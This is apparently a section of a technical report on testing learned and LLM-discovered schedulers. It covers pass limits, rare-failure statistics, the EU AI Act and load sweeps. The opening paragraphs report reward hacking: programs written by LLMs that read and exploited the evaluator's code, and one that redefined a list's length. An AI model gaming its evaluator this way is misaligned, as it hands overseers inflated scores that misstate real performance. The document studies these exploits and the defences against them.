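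Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used LLM-driven discovery to find programs that plan data transfers between cloud providers. Each program's score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). When they read the programs, they found that some written by Gemini 3.5 Flash located the evaluator's code, used it to try out alternatives and returned the best one, instead of planning transfers from the information provided. The best programs that didn't do this scored about 0.01, a cost of $99. Those that did typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. A reward-improvement test would have recorded a saving of a third, but the trick works only where the program can reach the evaluator's code.

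Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding every program that scored above 0.015. This filter is crude because it can discard a real breakthrough and miss programs that cheat but score below the cutoff.

Such cases can take over a search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones, so the rest of the search refines the exploit. The paper's remedy is a second AI agent that reads each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Such checks may catch only some exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that when AlphaEvolve was used in mathematics, exploits remained common even though another agent reviewed each evaluator for loopholes before the search began. One user reported a program that created a new type of list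 and changed what its length meant.

Most harmful programs don't cheat in this way. They just perform badly on something the evaluator never measured. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, examined 30 programs from three search systems and two language models, across five tasks such as scheduling database transactions and placing models on graphics processors. They took the highest-scoring program from each search and looked for valid workloads on which it did worse than the human-written original. They found 49 distinct weaknesses:

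| Weakness | Number found |
|---|---|
| Much longer run time | 25 |
| Much higher memory use | 11 |
| Crash or invalid result | 7 |
| Worse solution | 6 |

Reward can rise while the operation gets worse partly because of what the score leaves out. In transaction scheduling, the score depends on how quickly the scheduled transactions finish, but not on how long the scheduler takes to decide. The original program samples a few transactions at each step and picks the best. One replacement runs several kinds of search in succession and stores every partial schedule it examines. It scores well on small workloads, but on larger ones its run time and memory use grow so much that the scheduler could hold up the database.

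Another case involves copying a language model's busiest experts, which are parts of the model, so that several processors can share their load. The original program adds one copy at a time and recalculates the load after each. A replacement adds copies in batches of 20. With only eight experts, it reads past the end of its list and crashes. When it doesn't crash, it can balance the load less evenly than the original because it doesn't recalculate the load within a batch.

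These 49 weaknesses are not a failure rate, because Zhou and colleagues searched deliberately for bad workloads, some of which an operator may never encounter. They also shouldn't be added to the cloud-transfer exploits, because the causes differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how the evaluation of language models fails, distinguishes between manipulating the test environment, fitting the visible test cases, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and it warns against pooling them into one rate. The remedies differ too. Isolating the evaluator from the program stops the manipulation but has no effect on a scheduler that is simply slow.

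### Harm that arrives after the counting stops

Discounting can give almost no weight to harm that comes late in a run. With the train dispatcher's 20-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one hour into the shift counts for 16% of its value, and a reward two hours in counts for less than 3%. If the trains earn the same reward at every step, a deadlock two hours into an eight-hour shift would stop all traffic for the remaining six hours but lower the return by less than 3%. A candidate that caused this deadlock but earned 5% more in the first two hours would have a higher return than one that kept the trains running for the whole shift.

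Discounting makes training easier, but testers can score a policy trained on discounted rewards by its total undiscounted reward. They should expect the discounted and undiscounted totals to rank controllers differently at times.

Ending the run early also leaves out harm that appears later. Suppose 100 jobs arrive every hour and the candidate completes 98. After one hour, two jobs are waiting, which looks like noise. After a week, 336 are waiting, and the queue is still growing.

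A task in *Barbarians at the Gate* shows how a longer run can reveal such a problem. The scheduler has to finish jobs by a deadline at the lowest cost, using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Some early policies in the search cut costs aggressively and looked promising, but fell too far behind to meet the deadline. The evaluator detected this because it followed the jobs to their deadlines, whereas a test that ended halfway would have recorded mainly the savings.

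Unfinished jobs can also drop out of the average. Suppose the incumbent finishes 100 jobs in an average of ten minutes each. The candidate finishes the 90 small ones in six minutes each and never starts the ten large ones. If the average covers only completed jobs, the candidate improves it from ten minutes to six. If each large job counts as the 480 minutes it has waited by the end of the shift, the candidate's average is about 53 minutes.

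Simulators can silently lose jobs in this way. Before testing the learned scheduler DeepRM, Khilji and colleagues checked that their simulator wasn't dropping jobs on arrival. Later, in a severe test with distorted observations, one run never ended. They reported it as incomplete and left it out of the results, which was reasonable because they had already classed that level of distortion as unrealistic. In an acceptance test, though, a run that never ends may be the most important result. The pass rule should state in advance how to count such a run, because it has no completion time to include in an average.

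### Can designers repair the reward?

Each of the examples above can be repaired by changing the reward, whether by raising the weight on churn, penalising late requests, penalising deadlocks heavily or counting unfinished jobs. But Khilji and colleagues argue that no set of weights can solve the problem for service-level objectives. They regard such an objective as an invariant, something the system must always satisfy, and call it a "category error" to make it one term in a sum.

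They object that in a sum, enough of one good can make up for the loss of any other. Suppose the railway counts a deadlocked shift as 20,300 delay-minutes, and the incumbent averages 500 per shift. A candidate that averages 300 in ordinary shifts can then deadlock in up to 1% of shifts and still match the incumbent. One that averages only 100 can deadlock in almost 2%. The test therefore allows more deadlocks the more punctual a dispatcher is on ordinary days, a rule few railways would knowingly choose.

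A weighted reward can be defended on the grounds that operators routinely trade violations against other goals. A target of 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds allows 1% to be late, and a cloud provider that refunds customers after an outage has put a price on the outage. "Invariant" describes a rule against collisions better than it describes most service-level objectives. Where a violation can be traded against other goals, a sum with the right weights is a sensible way to express the trade.

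For violations that should almost never happen, defenders of the single reward can propose a very large penalty. In the railway example, the deadlock price at which the candidate breaks even is

price = 300 + 200/p

where p is the share of shifts with a deadlock. At 1%, this gives the 20,300 above. At one shift in a thousand, it gives 200,300, and at one in ten thousand, about two million. No finite price rules out every deadlock rate, although a high enough price can rule out every rate that the operator considers unacceptable.

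The deadlock penalty matters only if a deadlock occurs during the test. The candidate that deadlocks in 1% of shifts has no deadlocks in 74% of 30-shift tests, and it then passes whether the penalty is 20,000 delay-minutes or 20 billion. A huge penalty can also make training harder, because a few disastrous runs dominate the average and the policy may learn to do as little as possible. For example, it may let only one train at a time onto the line, because that never causes a deadlock.

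Zhou and colleagues changed one of the search systems so that a tool checked every new program for weaknesses, and any program with a weakness received a penalty of −100. The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the improvement on the original score shrank in two of the tasks, from 49% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling and from 19% to zero in placing models on graphics processors. When they had only warned the language model about the four kinds of weakness, examples of all four remained.

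Part of the original improvement had apparently come from making run time, memory use or reliability worse. But in the task of copying experts, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.153 once the penalty was in place, so rejecting fragile programs may have led the search to a better one. The experiment covered only one search system and one language model. The same tool guided the search and judged the final programs, so a different tool might still reveal weaknesses.

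This result probably does not support the single reward. Transaction-scheduling scores run into the thousands, so subtracting 100 would hardly have changed the ranking. The penalty probably replaced the score, which would make it a veto. The cloud deadline task has an explicit veto. A policy is valid only if every job meets its deadline, and cost matters only among valid policies. The final policy still cut costs by 26% on average, so a strict rule does not necessarily eliminate the gain.

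A constrained Markov decision process builds such limits into training. It keeps the reward and the violations apart:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost of violations at step t and d is the limit. A common training method subtracts λ times the violation cost from the reward, then raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The designer chooses a limit in real units, and the algorithm finds the weight. The advertising controller at JD.com adjusts its weight on computation for a similar purpose. Khilji and colleagues themselves suggest constrained processes as one way to represent what an operator has promised, so their objection is to freely chosen weights and not to mathematical objectives as such.

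This answers much of the objection, because better performance elsewhere can no longer make up for extra violations. But the limit usually applies to an expected value, so good shifts can still offset bad ones. If the formula also discounts violations, late ones still count for little. The algorithm enforces the limit only in the simulator or records it trains on. A dispatcher that keeps deadlocks below one per thousand shifts in simulation may cause more on a real line, where drivers react late and doors jam.

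Even with a perfect objective, the outcome would still need testing, because training can fall short of the objective. An operator also can't tell from the total how often the line will deadlock. A mean of 347 delay-minutes could come from the candidate in the example or from one that has a delay of 347 minutes in every shift and never deadlocks. A test based on the mean would give both the same score, though no railway would consider them equal. Chakravarthy and colleagues likewise warn that reward statistics miss properties such as stability.

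The same test runs can supply the missing numbers if testers count deadlocks, late requests and reconfigurations separately. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting such measures side by side because readers can then apply the weights that suit their own site. Readers can't recover the separate measures from a total. Separate reporting does make it possible again to pick whichever measure looks best, so the operator has to decide before the test which measures count and what value each must reach.

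A team that keeps retraining until a candidate passes is selecting for these measures, just as a program search selects for its score. *Let the Barbarians In* advises researchers to use diverse test cases and to restrict which parts of the code a search may edit. For an acceptance test, this means measuring outcomes with code that the candidate cannot access, on workloads that the team has not already used to choose it.

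## How are pass limits set, and how many test runs do they need?

A pass limit is the value of an operational measure that a candidate must meet, whatever its other results. For a train dispatcher, a railway might require that fewer than one shift in a thousand ends in deadlock, that throughput falls by less than 1%, and that no train company's average delay rises by more than 30 seconds. The railway would then use reward only to rank the candidates that meet all three limits.

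The rule rejects a candidate that narrowly misses one limit, even if that candidate earns 30% more reward than any other. An operator who would regret that rejection is willing to trade the measure for other gains, and should give it a weight in the reward instead of a limit. Limits suit outcomes that the operator would not accept in exchange for any plausible gain, and there are usually only a few of these.

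### Limits from contracts and service-level objectives

A usable pass limit specifies the measure, the workload, the period and the strength of evidence required. For example, "trains should not get stuck" could become a requirement that tests show with 95% confidence that, under last year's timetable and disturbances, staff would have to break a deadlock in fewer than 0.1% of eight-hour shifts.

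Pass limits often come from a contract or an SLO, but the operator can rarely copy the number unchanged, because it covers the whole service and the controller is only one part. Suppose an SLO lets 1% of requests take longer than 200 milliseconds, and the network and database already push 0.6% past that limit. If the autoscaler delays different requests, it can push at most another 0.4% past the limit. A candidate that does this to 0.8% of requests in a test without the real network and database would seem to meet the SLO but would break it in service.

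The current controller may already miss the target. If it answers 98.5% of requests on time and the target is 99%, a strict pass limit of 99% rejects a candidate that reaches 98.8% and leaves the worse controller running. The operator can set an interim limit, such as the current controller's 98.5%, but only before seeing the candidate's results. Otherwise the operator may be tempted to set the limit just below whatever the candidate achieved.

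### Limits relative to the incumbent

Many measures appear in no contract, and for these the incumbent is the natural reference. Demanding a proven improvement on every measure would be too strict, though. A candidate with exactly the incumbent's throughput has only a 5% chance of getting a 95% lower bound above zero. The operator therefore states the largest loss that would still be acceptable, called the non-inferiority margin. The term comes from drug trials, in which researchers often need to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. With a margin of 1%, the rule is

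accept on throughput if L > −1%

where L is the 95% lower confidence bound on the change in throughput. Testers can compute L from paired runs, as in the reward-improvement test.

Suppose throughput falls by 0.2% on average over 56 paired runs, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3%. L is then −0.2 − 1.67 × 3/√56, or about −0.87%, and the candidate passes despite the small measured loss. With the same mean and standard deviation over only 30 pairs, L is about −1.13% and the candidate fails. A candidate passes only if there is enough evidence that its loss is acceptable, so running fewer pairs makes it harder to pass.

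Testers often make the mistake of accepting a candidate because they found no statistically significant fall in throughput. Over five pairs with the same spread, even a measured fall of 2% would not be significant, so this rule makes the least informative tests the easiest to pass.

If the two controllers are in fact equal, the number of pairs that gives the candidate an 80% chance of passing is roughly

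n = 6.2 × s²/m²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the margin. With s at 3% and m at 1%, n is about 56. Halving the margin multiplies the number by four, to about 223. So does a candidate whose true throughput is 0.5% lower, because only half the margin then separates it from the limit.

The team should set the margin, which is how much performance a candidate may lose and still pass, according to how much harm that loss would do rather than how many tests it can run. In a cluster of 10,000 machines, losing 1% of throughput is equivalent to losing the work of 100 machines. Google says it recovers 0.7% of its computing resources with the AlphaEvolve heuristic, so a 1% margin would let a later candidate pass even if it lost that whole gain.

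Losses can also add up over successive replacements. If each new controller may be 1% worse than the one before, ten replacements can cut throughput by almost 10% even though every controller passes its test. An operator can prevent this by also testing every candidate against one fixed comparator, such as the original hand-written rule.

Another weakness of relative limits is that an easy workload makes them easy to meet. If the cluster is half empty during the test, any reasonable scheduler finishes every job, and the differences between schedulers are close to zero. A non-inferiority test then passes the candidate, although a reward-improvement test would fail it. Testers can guard against this by including a scheduler they know is worse, such as one that picks machines at random, and checking that it fails.

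### How many runs a rare failure needs

Deadlocks, crashes and lost jobs call for a different calculation, because a test may not contain any. If a controller fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 100 runs, this is 37%, so a test of that size misses the fault more than a third of the time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

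(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n. The exact formula requires 299 such runs to support "below 1%" and 2,995 to support "below 0.1%". If each run is an eight-hour shift, 2,995 shifts would occupy a real line for 2.7 years. The simulator in which Schneider and colleagues trained their dispatcher simulated eight years of traffic in 72 hours, and at that speed the same test would take about a day.

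A rule that allows no failures rejects many good candidates. A controller that fails once in a thousand runs is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Allowing a failure or two costs more runs but treats such a controller more fairly:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to support "below 1%" | Chance that a controller with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
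|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Testers have to choose a row before the first run. If they plan 299 runs but extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs gets two chances to pass. Its probability of acceptance rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

Comparing a candidate's rate of rare failures with the incumbent's takes far more runs. Suppose long records show that the incumbent deadlocks in 0.1% of shifts, and the operator wants evidence that the candidate's rate is below twice that. A series of 1,497 runs without a deadlock would be enough, but a candidate with the same deadlock rate as the incumbent would achieve this only 22% of the time. To pass such a candidate 80% of the time, testers need about 9,700 runs and must allow up to 12 deadlocks.

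These counts assume independent runs. If 300 runs use only 30 different days of recorded arrivals, a fault that depends on the day's arrivals has 30 chances to appear, so the test has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of days.

A measured failure rate also depends on the test conditions. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a learned component's error rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, based on the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use. Suppose a dispatcher deadlocks in 10% of shifts with a line closure and never otherwise. If 1% of shifts have closures, it deadlocks in 0.1% of all shifts. If summer engineering works raise closures to 5% of shifts, the deadlock rate rises to 0.5%, although the controller hasn't changed.

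### Making rare conditions common

Testers can produce rare failures more quickly in simulation by making the conditions that cause them more frequent, then correcting the results for this change. This is importance sampling again, but applied to events outside the controller rather than to its decisions.

Suppose a dispatcher can deadlock when two sets of points fail in the same shift, which the simulator's fault model makes happen in one shift in 10,000. The testers run 1,000 shifts and make both sets fail in half of them. Each of those 500 shifts gets the weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 150 of them end in deadlock, the estimated deadlock rate is

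150 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00003

or about one shift in 33,000. The standard error is about 7.5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need nearly six million shifts for the same precision.

The gain applies only to the kind of failure the testers thought of. The other 500 shifts each have a weight of about 2, so one deadlock among them would raise the estimate to about 0.002, nearly 70 times as high. Even if all 500 are clean, deadlocks with some other cause could still occur at a rate of up to 0.6%, by the rule of three. Reporting only the figure of one in 33,000 would therefore claim far more than the runs support.

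Splitting relies less on guessing the cause. Testers define stages on the way to a deadlock, such as two, four and six trains standing still at once. Whenever a simulated shift reaches a stage, they copy it several times and continue each copy with different random events. Suppose one shift in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten at each stage reaches the next, and deadlock comes after the third stage. The deadlock rate is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method works poorly when deadlocks skip the chosen stages, for example when two trains meet on a single track while the rest of the line is moving.

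Both methods depend on a correct model of the faults. The figure of one shift in 10,000 might come from multiplying two failure rates of 1%, on the assumption that the two sets of points fail independently. If snow tends to disable both together, they may both fail in one shift in 500, which would make the true deadlock rate 20 times the estimate. The standard error would not include this mistake, because it measures only the randomness of the simulation. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. Testers can rerun the calculation with pessimistic fault rates. If the candidate passes only with the optimistic rates, they need better fault records before more simulation.

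### Requiring every limit at once

Eight pass limits don't each need a stricter error rate, because a candidate has to pass all of them. Running many tests usually produces more false positives when passing any one is enough. If a team accepted any candidate that improved at least one of eight independent measures, a candidate that improved none would pass up to 34% of the time at a 5% error rate per test.

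A candidate that violates only the deadlock limit can be wrongly accepted only if it passes the deadlock test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The seven other tests cannot raise that chance. If the candidate also violates a second limit, it must wrongly pass both tests. The chance of a wrong acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however many limits there are. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

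Another reason to keep the list of limits short is that each added limit makes a good candidate more likely to fail. A candidate that passes each of eight independent limits 95% of the time passes all eight only 66% of the time. In practice the results tend to be correlated, since a congested shift worsens delay and throughput together. The chance of passing all eight then lies between 66% and 95%. To give a good candidate a 90% chance of passing eight independent limits, testers must raise its chance of passing each one to 98.7%, which takes about 38% more runs for limits on averages such as throughput.

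The 5% error rate applies to one candidate. As with the reward-improvement test, the risk grows with each additional candidate tested, and ranking the candidates that pass by reward doesn't reduce it. A team with ten candidates can first rank them by reward on separate workloads and test only the best one against the limits. Or it can test all ten at an error rate of 0.5% each, which keeps the total at or below 5%. For a limit of 1% with no failures allowed, this second option raises the number of runs per candidate from 299 to 528, a modest increase if the runs are simulated.

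### Algorithms that check their own limits

Some learning algorithms include such a test and refuse to return a policy that fails it. Thomas and co-authors (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more functions gᵢ that are positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and an error rate δᵢ for each. For every i, the algorithm must satisfy

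Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

where D is the training data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns. For a dispatcher, g₁ could be the deadlock rate minus 0.001. An algorithm that lacks enough evidence may return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable.

The procedure resembles the 2015 safety test by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, except that the user can set several limits on measures other than the return. The algorithm was tested on two problems outside scheduling. In one experiment, it predicted university grades from the entrance exams of 43,303 students in Brazil. Ordinary regression overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, while the Seldonian versions kept the gap within the user's limit. In the other, it adjusted insulin doses in a diabetes simulator without making dangerously low blood sugar more frequent.

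The guarantee assumes that future data will come from the same source as D and that D is sufficient to estimate each gᵢ. If a scheduling team has only the incumbent's records, it has to estimate the candidate's deadlock rate by importance weighting, and the weights become unmanageable over long runs. The number of runs needed also depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measure with a known range, requires 14,979 clean runs to support "below 1%", while the exact formula for yes-or-no outcomes requires 299.

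Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, adjusts the candidate until it meets the limit, by mixing it with a safe policy whose risk is already acceptable. In each situation, the probability of an action a becomes proportional to

min(π_new(a), β × π_safe(a))

where β controls how far the mixture may depart from the safe policy. Suppose the safe autoscaler adds a copy with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8. With β at 1.2, the two terms are 0.6 for adding a copy and 0.2 for doing nothing, so the mixture adds a copy 75% of the time. The algorithm begins with a small β and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the risk from the safe policy's records, adds an allowance in case the next decision has the worst possible outcome, and stops before the total exceeds the limit.

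The result is a bound on the expected loss:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where α is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen β would typically change, relative to its size, if one record were different. For a limit of 1%, a largest loss of 1 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 2%, twice the limit. This is also a weaker kind of guarantee than the one behind 299 clean runs. If all records have equal weight and contain no violations, 99 are enough for a limit of 1%, because the method controls the average risk over all the sets of records the operator might have collected. An unlucky set can still lead to a policy with a higher risk.

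In a molecular sequence design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon infeasible. The method reduced this share, and with limits above 60% it also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. In a second task, selecting training data, it kept violations within a 20% limit. These limits are far looser than an operator would choose for deadlocks.

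Applying the method to schedulers would raise further problems. The method requires both policies to give some probability to the same actions, which rules out a fixed-rule incumbent. It also assumes that changing the policy doesn't change the mix of situations, but a dispatcher's choices determine where the trains will be an hour later. Treating a whole shift as a single action would avoid this problem, but the ratio of the two policies' probabilities would then be a product over thousands of decisions. The method looks more suitable for one-off decisions with quick results, such as how much computation to give a single request.

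### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*). A reward-improvement test with a fixed error rate could arguably meet this requirement. But Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. This comes close to requiring a separate pass limit for each hazard, since a low risk from one can't offset a high risk from another. The article gives no numbers, so providers have to choose and justify their own.

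Few of the controllers described here would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk category includes AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and a member state must have formally identified the operator as critical. The guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance or cost. Cloud and data-centre services are on the list of critical sectors, but the Commission's example of a high-risk system there is a fire alarm controller. The Commission does not count network optimisation or load prediction as high-risk, and cluster schedulers and autoscalers would presumably be excluded too.

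Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its function than on how much disruption it could cause. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. It also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. By the same reasoning, a cloud scheduler would probably not be high-risk even if its failure took a hospital's records offline.

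Railways come under the Act's rules for regulated products. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page lists an AI system on a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions as an example of a safety function. Improving a service's efficiency is not a safety function, but a system built for efficiency can still be a safety component if its failure could injure someone, as with a system that closes lift doors. A learned dispatcher therefore seems not to be a safety component as long as the interlocking alone prevents collisions. Article 9 doesn't apply directly even to rail systems that do qualify, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements to separate rail legislation.

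The clearest example of a high-risk scheduler is one that schedules people. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a retail or logistics company whose system assigns shifts using workers' punctuality, ratings and record of declining shifts. The system is high-risk because it evaluates workers' behaviour and affects their pay. Its provider would need thresholds for its effects on workers, which staffing costs and unfilled shifts would not measure.

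The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and employment systems and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Routine retraining with the same architecture and purpose may not count as such a change, although each retrained version is still a new candidate for testing.

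Providers will find few numbers in official standards so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

### Functional-safety standards

Engineers who build electronic safety systems already use numerical failure limits. The basic international standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the first level requires a probability of failure on demand below one in ten, and the fourth below one in 10,000. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a learned classifier's error rate is its probability of failure on demand when a single wrong answer counts as a failure.

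By the rule of three, the fourth level would take about 30,000 demands without a failure. For functions that work continuously, it requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take about 34,000 years of failure-free operation to support at 95% confidence. For conventional safety software held to that standard, engineers rely on precise specifications, reviews and a controlled development process rather than on test runs. A learned component has no specification detailed enough to review in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that ultra-high reliability is unlikely for learned models, in which testers easily find failures.

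The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers learned components. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three highest safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, goes further but sets no binding requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A large neural network would belong to the second class at best.

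The technical report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that operates alongside one. A learned dispatcher behind a conventional interlocking is the second kind, provided it cannot interfere with the interlocking. The safety argument then depends on the interlocking, whose developers can follow the established process. But the interlocking doesn't prevent deadlocks, and a deadlock isn't dangerous under these standards, so the railway has to set its own limit on deadlocks.

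## How are throughput and latency tested?

Testers measure throughput and latency by running a controller at several offered loads (rates at which work arrives), because results at a single load can hide differences between controllers. For example, if 80 jobs arrive per second, a scheduler that can handle 100 per second and one that can handle 96 both complete 80, so their throughput is the same.

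The two schedulers differ in capacity, the highest offered load at which the queue remains stable. A stable queue may lengthen during a burst, but it doesn't grow without limit. Above capacity, work arrives faster than the system completes it, and delays grow for as long as the load lasts. Capacity depends on the scheduler as well as the hardware, since a scheduler that leaves machines idle while jobs wait wastes machine time.

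A test that runs one job at a time can't measure capacity. Timilsina and Shannigrahi ran their jobs in sequence, so their results don't show what happens when fifty jobs arrive together and the learned scheduler selects the same machine for all of them.

### Why a small loss of capacity matters

The simplest model of a queue has one server. If the server can complete μ jobs a second and λ jobs a second arrive, then

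mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

where the time in system includes both waiting and service. The formula assumes that jobs arrive independently at a constant average rate, that service times follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones), that the queue has unlimited room and that λ is below μ. It describes the long run, after the effect of starting with an empty queue has worn off. If the server also takes jobs in order of arrival, the 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean.

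| Offered load (jobs/s) | Mean and 99th percentile, capacity 100 | Mean and 99th percentile, capacity 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms, 230 ms | 62.5 ms, 288 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms, 461 ms | 167 ms, 768 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms, 921 ms | 1,000 ms, 4,605 ms |
| 98 | 500 ms, 2,303 ms | queue grows by 2 jobs/s |

At 80 jobs a second, a 4% loss of capacity adds 12.5 milliseconds to the mean latency, and both controllers would meet a target of answering 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds. At 95 jobs a second, the same loss makes the mean latency five times as long, because the spare capacity, μ − λ, falls from five jobs a second to one.

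Real systems break some of these assumptions, but latency still rises steeply near capacity. If every job takes the same time, the mean latencies at 95 jobs a second are about 105 and 505 milliseconds, still almost a fivefold difference. Bursty arrivals make delays longer than those in the table. A candidate can therefore pass a test at an ordinary weekday load and fail on the busiest day of the year.

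### Raising the load in steps

In a load sweep, testers raise the offered load in steps and measure how the queue responds at each one.

1. Choose a mix of jobs that matches the real workload, and start well below the expected capacity.
2. Hold the load constant and discard the first part of the step, while the queue is still settling.
3. Record the queue length at regular intervals and fit a straight line to it.
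4. If the slope is close to zero, raise the load and repeat.
5. If the queue keeps growing, repeat the step for longer to confirm it. Capacity lies between this load and the last stable one.

Steps need to be longer when the arrival rate is near capacity. If a system can process 96 jobs a second, ten minutes at 98 jobs a second would add about 1,200 jobs to the queue. Random variation over ten minutes is about 340 jobs, so the growth is easy to see. At 96.5 jobs a second, the expected growth is only 300 jobs, which a ten-minute step can't distinguish from chance. At 95 jobs a second, the queue takes many minutes to settle at its usual length of about 95 jobs, so a short step may record only the rise, making a stable queue look unstable.

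A quicker way to compare two controllers is to overload both and count completed jobs. With 110 jobs arriving every second, the controllers in the table would complete about 60,000 and 57,600 jobs in ten minutes. The difference is seven times its standard error. The method works only if overload doesn't change the capacity. A scheduler that examines every waiting job before each decision, for example, gets slower as the queue grows.

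Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2027), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, used a sweep of this kind on Venus, a learned scheduler for Linux computers that keep a security log of what every program does. An attacker can flood such a log with harmless events until the logging program falls behind and loses the important ones. Venus can slow down the programs that produce the flood. It uses a small neural network to assign each task to one of four queues, three of which must wait a minimum time between turns.

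With one of the two logging programs in the study, the default Linux scheduler began to lose events at about 4.0 million a second, while Venus levelled off at 3.96 million and lost none. The schedulers had nearly equal capacity and differed mainly in what happened when the load exceeded it. Lost events also complicate speed comparisons. In the two benchmarks that produced the most events, Venus was on average 49% slower than the default scheduler with the same logging program, but the default had lost 39% of the events in one benchmark and 6% in the other. Testers should therefore count lost work before comparing finishing times.

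### How a scheduler can waste capacity

Services that run large language models provide a clear example of a scheduler that becomes unstable while the hardware still has room. A language model reads a prompt and then writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. The server processes tokens from many requests together in batches. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, measured how long a batch of b tokens takes. For one model on one graphics processor, the result was close to

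time = 11.28 + 35.47 × ⌈b/128⌉ milliseconds

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A batch of 1,024 tokens takes 295 milliseconds, a rate of 3,471 tokens a second. A batch of 64 takes 47 milliseconds, or only 1,369 tokens a second, because the server pays for a full block of 128. Half-empty batches therefore waste capacity.

Dai and colleagues prove that no scheduler can remain stable if tokens arrive faster than the server can process them in full batches. Below that limit, a scheduler is stable if it fills every batch whenever enough tokens are waiting and doesn't keep passing over old requests. Two well-known hand-written schedulers, FasterTransformer and the original version of vLLM, don't meet this condition because they never mix prompt tokens and answer tokens in a batch. In an experiment, both became unstable at 14 requests a second, averaging 241 tokens each, although the calculated capacity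 with full batches of 1,024 tokens was 14.4 requests a second. Current versions of vLLM can mix prompt and answer tokens.

When requests pass through several servers and their routes form a loop, as can happen with AI agents that call one another, queues can grow even if every server fills its batches and the load is below capacity. Testing each server separately would miss this.

Capacity also depends on the mix of requests. A server must hold a request's prompt and its answer so far in memory until the answer is complete. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, show that a request with l prompt tokens and o answer tokens uses at least

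l × o + (o + o²)/2

units of memory, counted as tokens held for one step. A prompt of 200 tokens with an answer of 100 uses 25,050 units. A prompt of 100 with an answer of 200 uses 40,100, although both requests contain 300 tokens. If the memory holds 100,000 tokens, no scheduler can sustain more than about 4.0 requests per step of the first mix or 2.5 of the second. A sweep with the wrong mix could overstate capacity by 60%.

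Throughput results also depend on the unit of measurement. In one second, a server that writes 1,000 tokens a second can finish one 1,000-token answer or 100 ten-token answers. Dong and Cao point out that a scheduler that favours long requests may look good in tokens per second while it completes few requests. The pass limit should use the unit the operator has promised to customers.

### Learned schedulers with a stability guarantee

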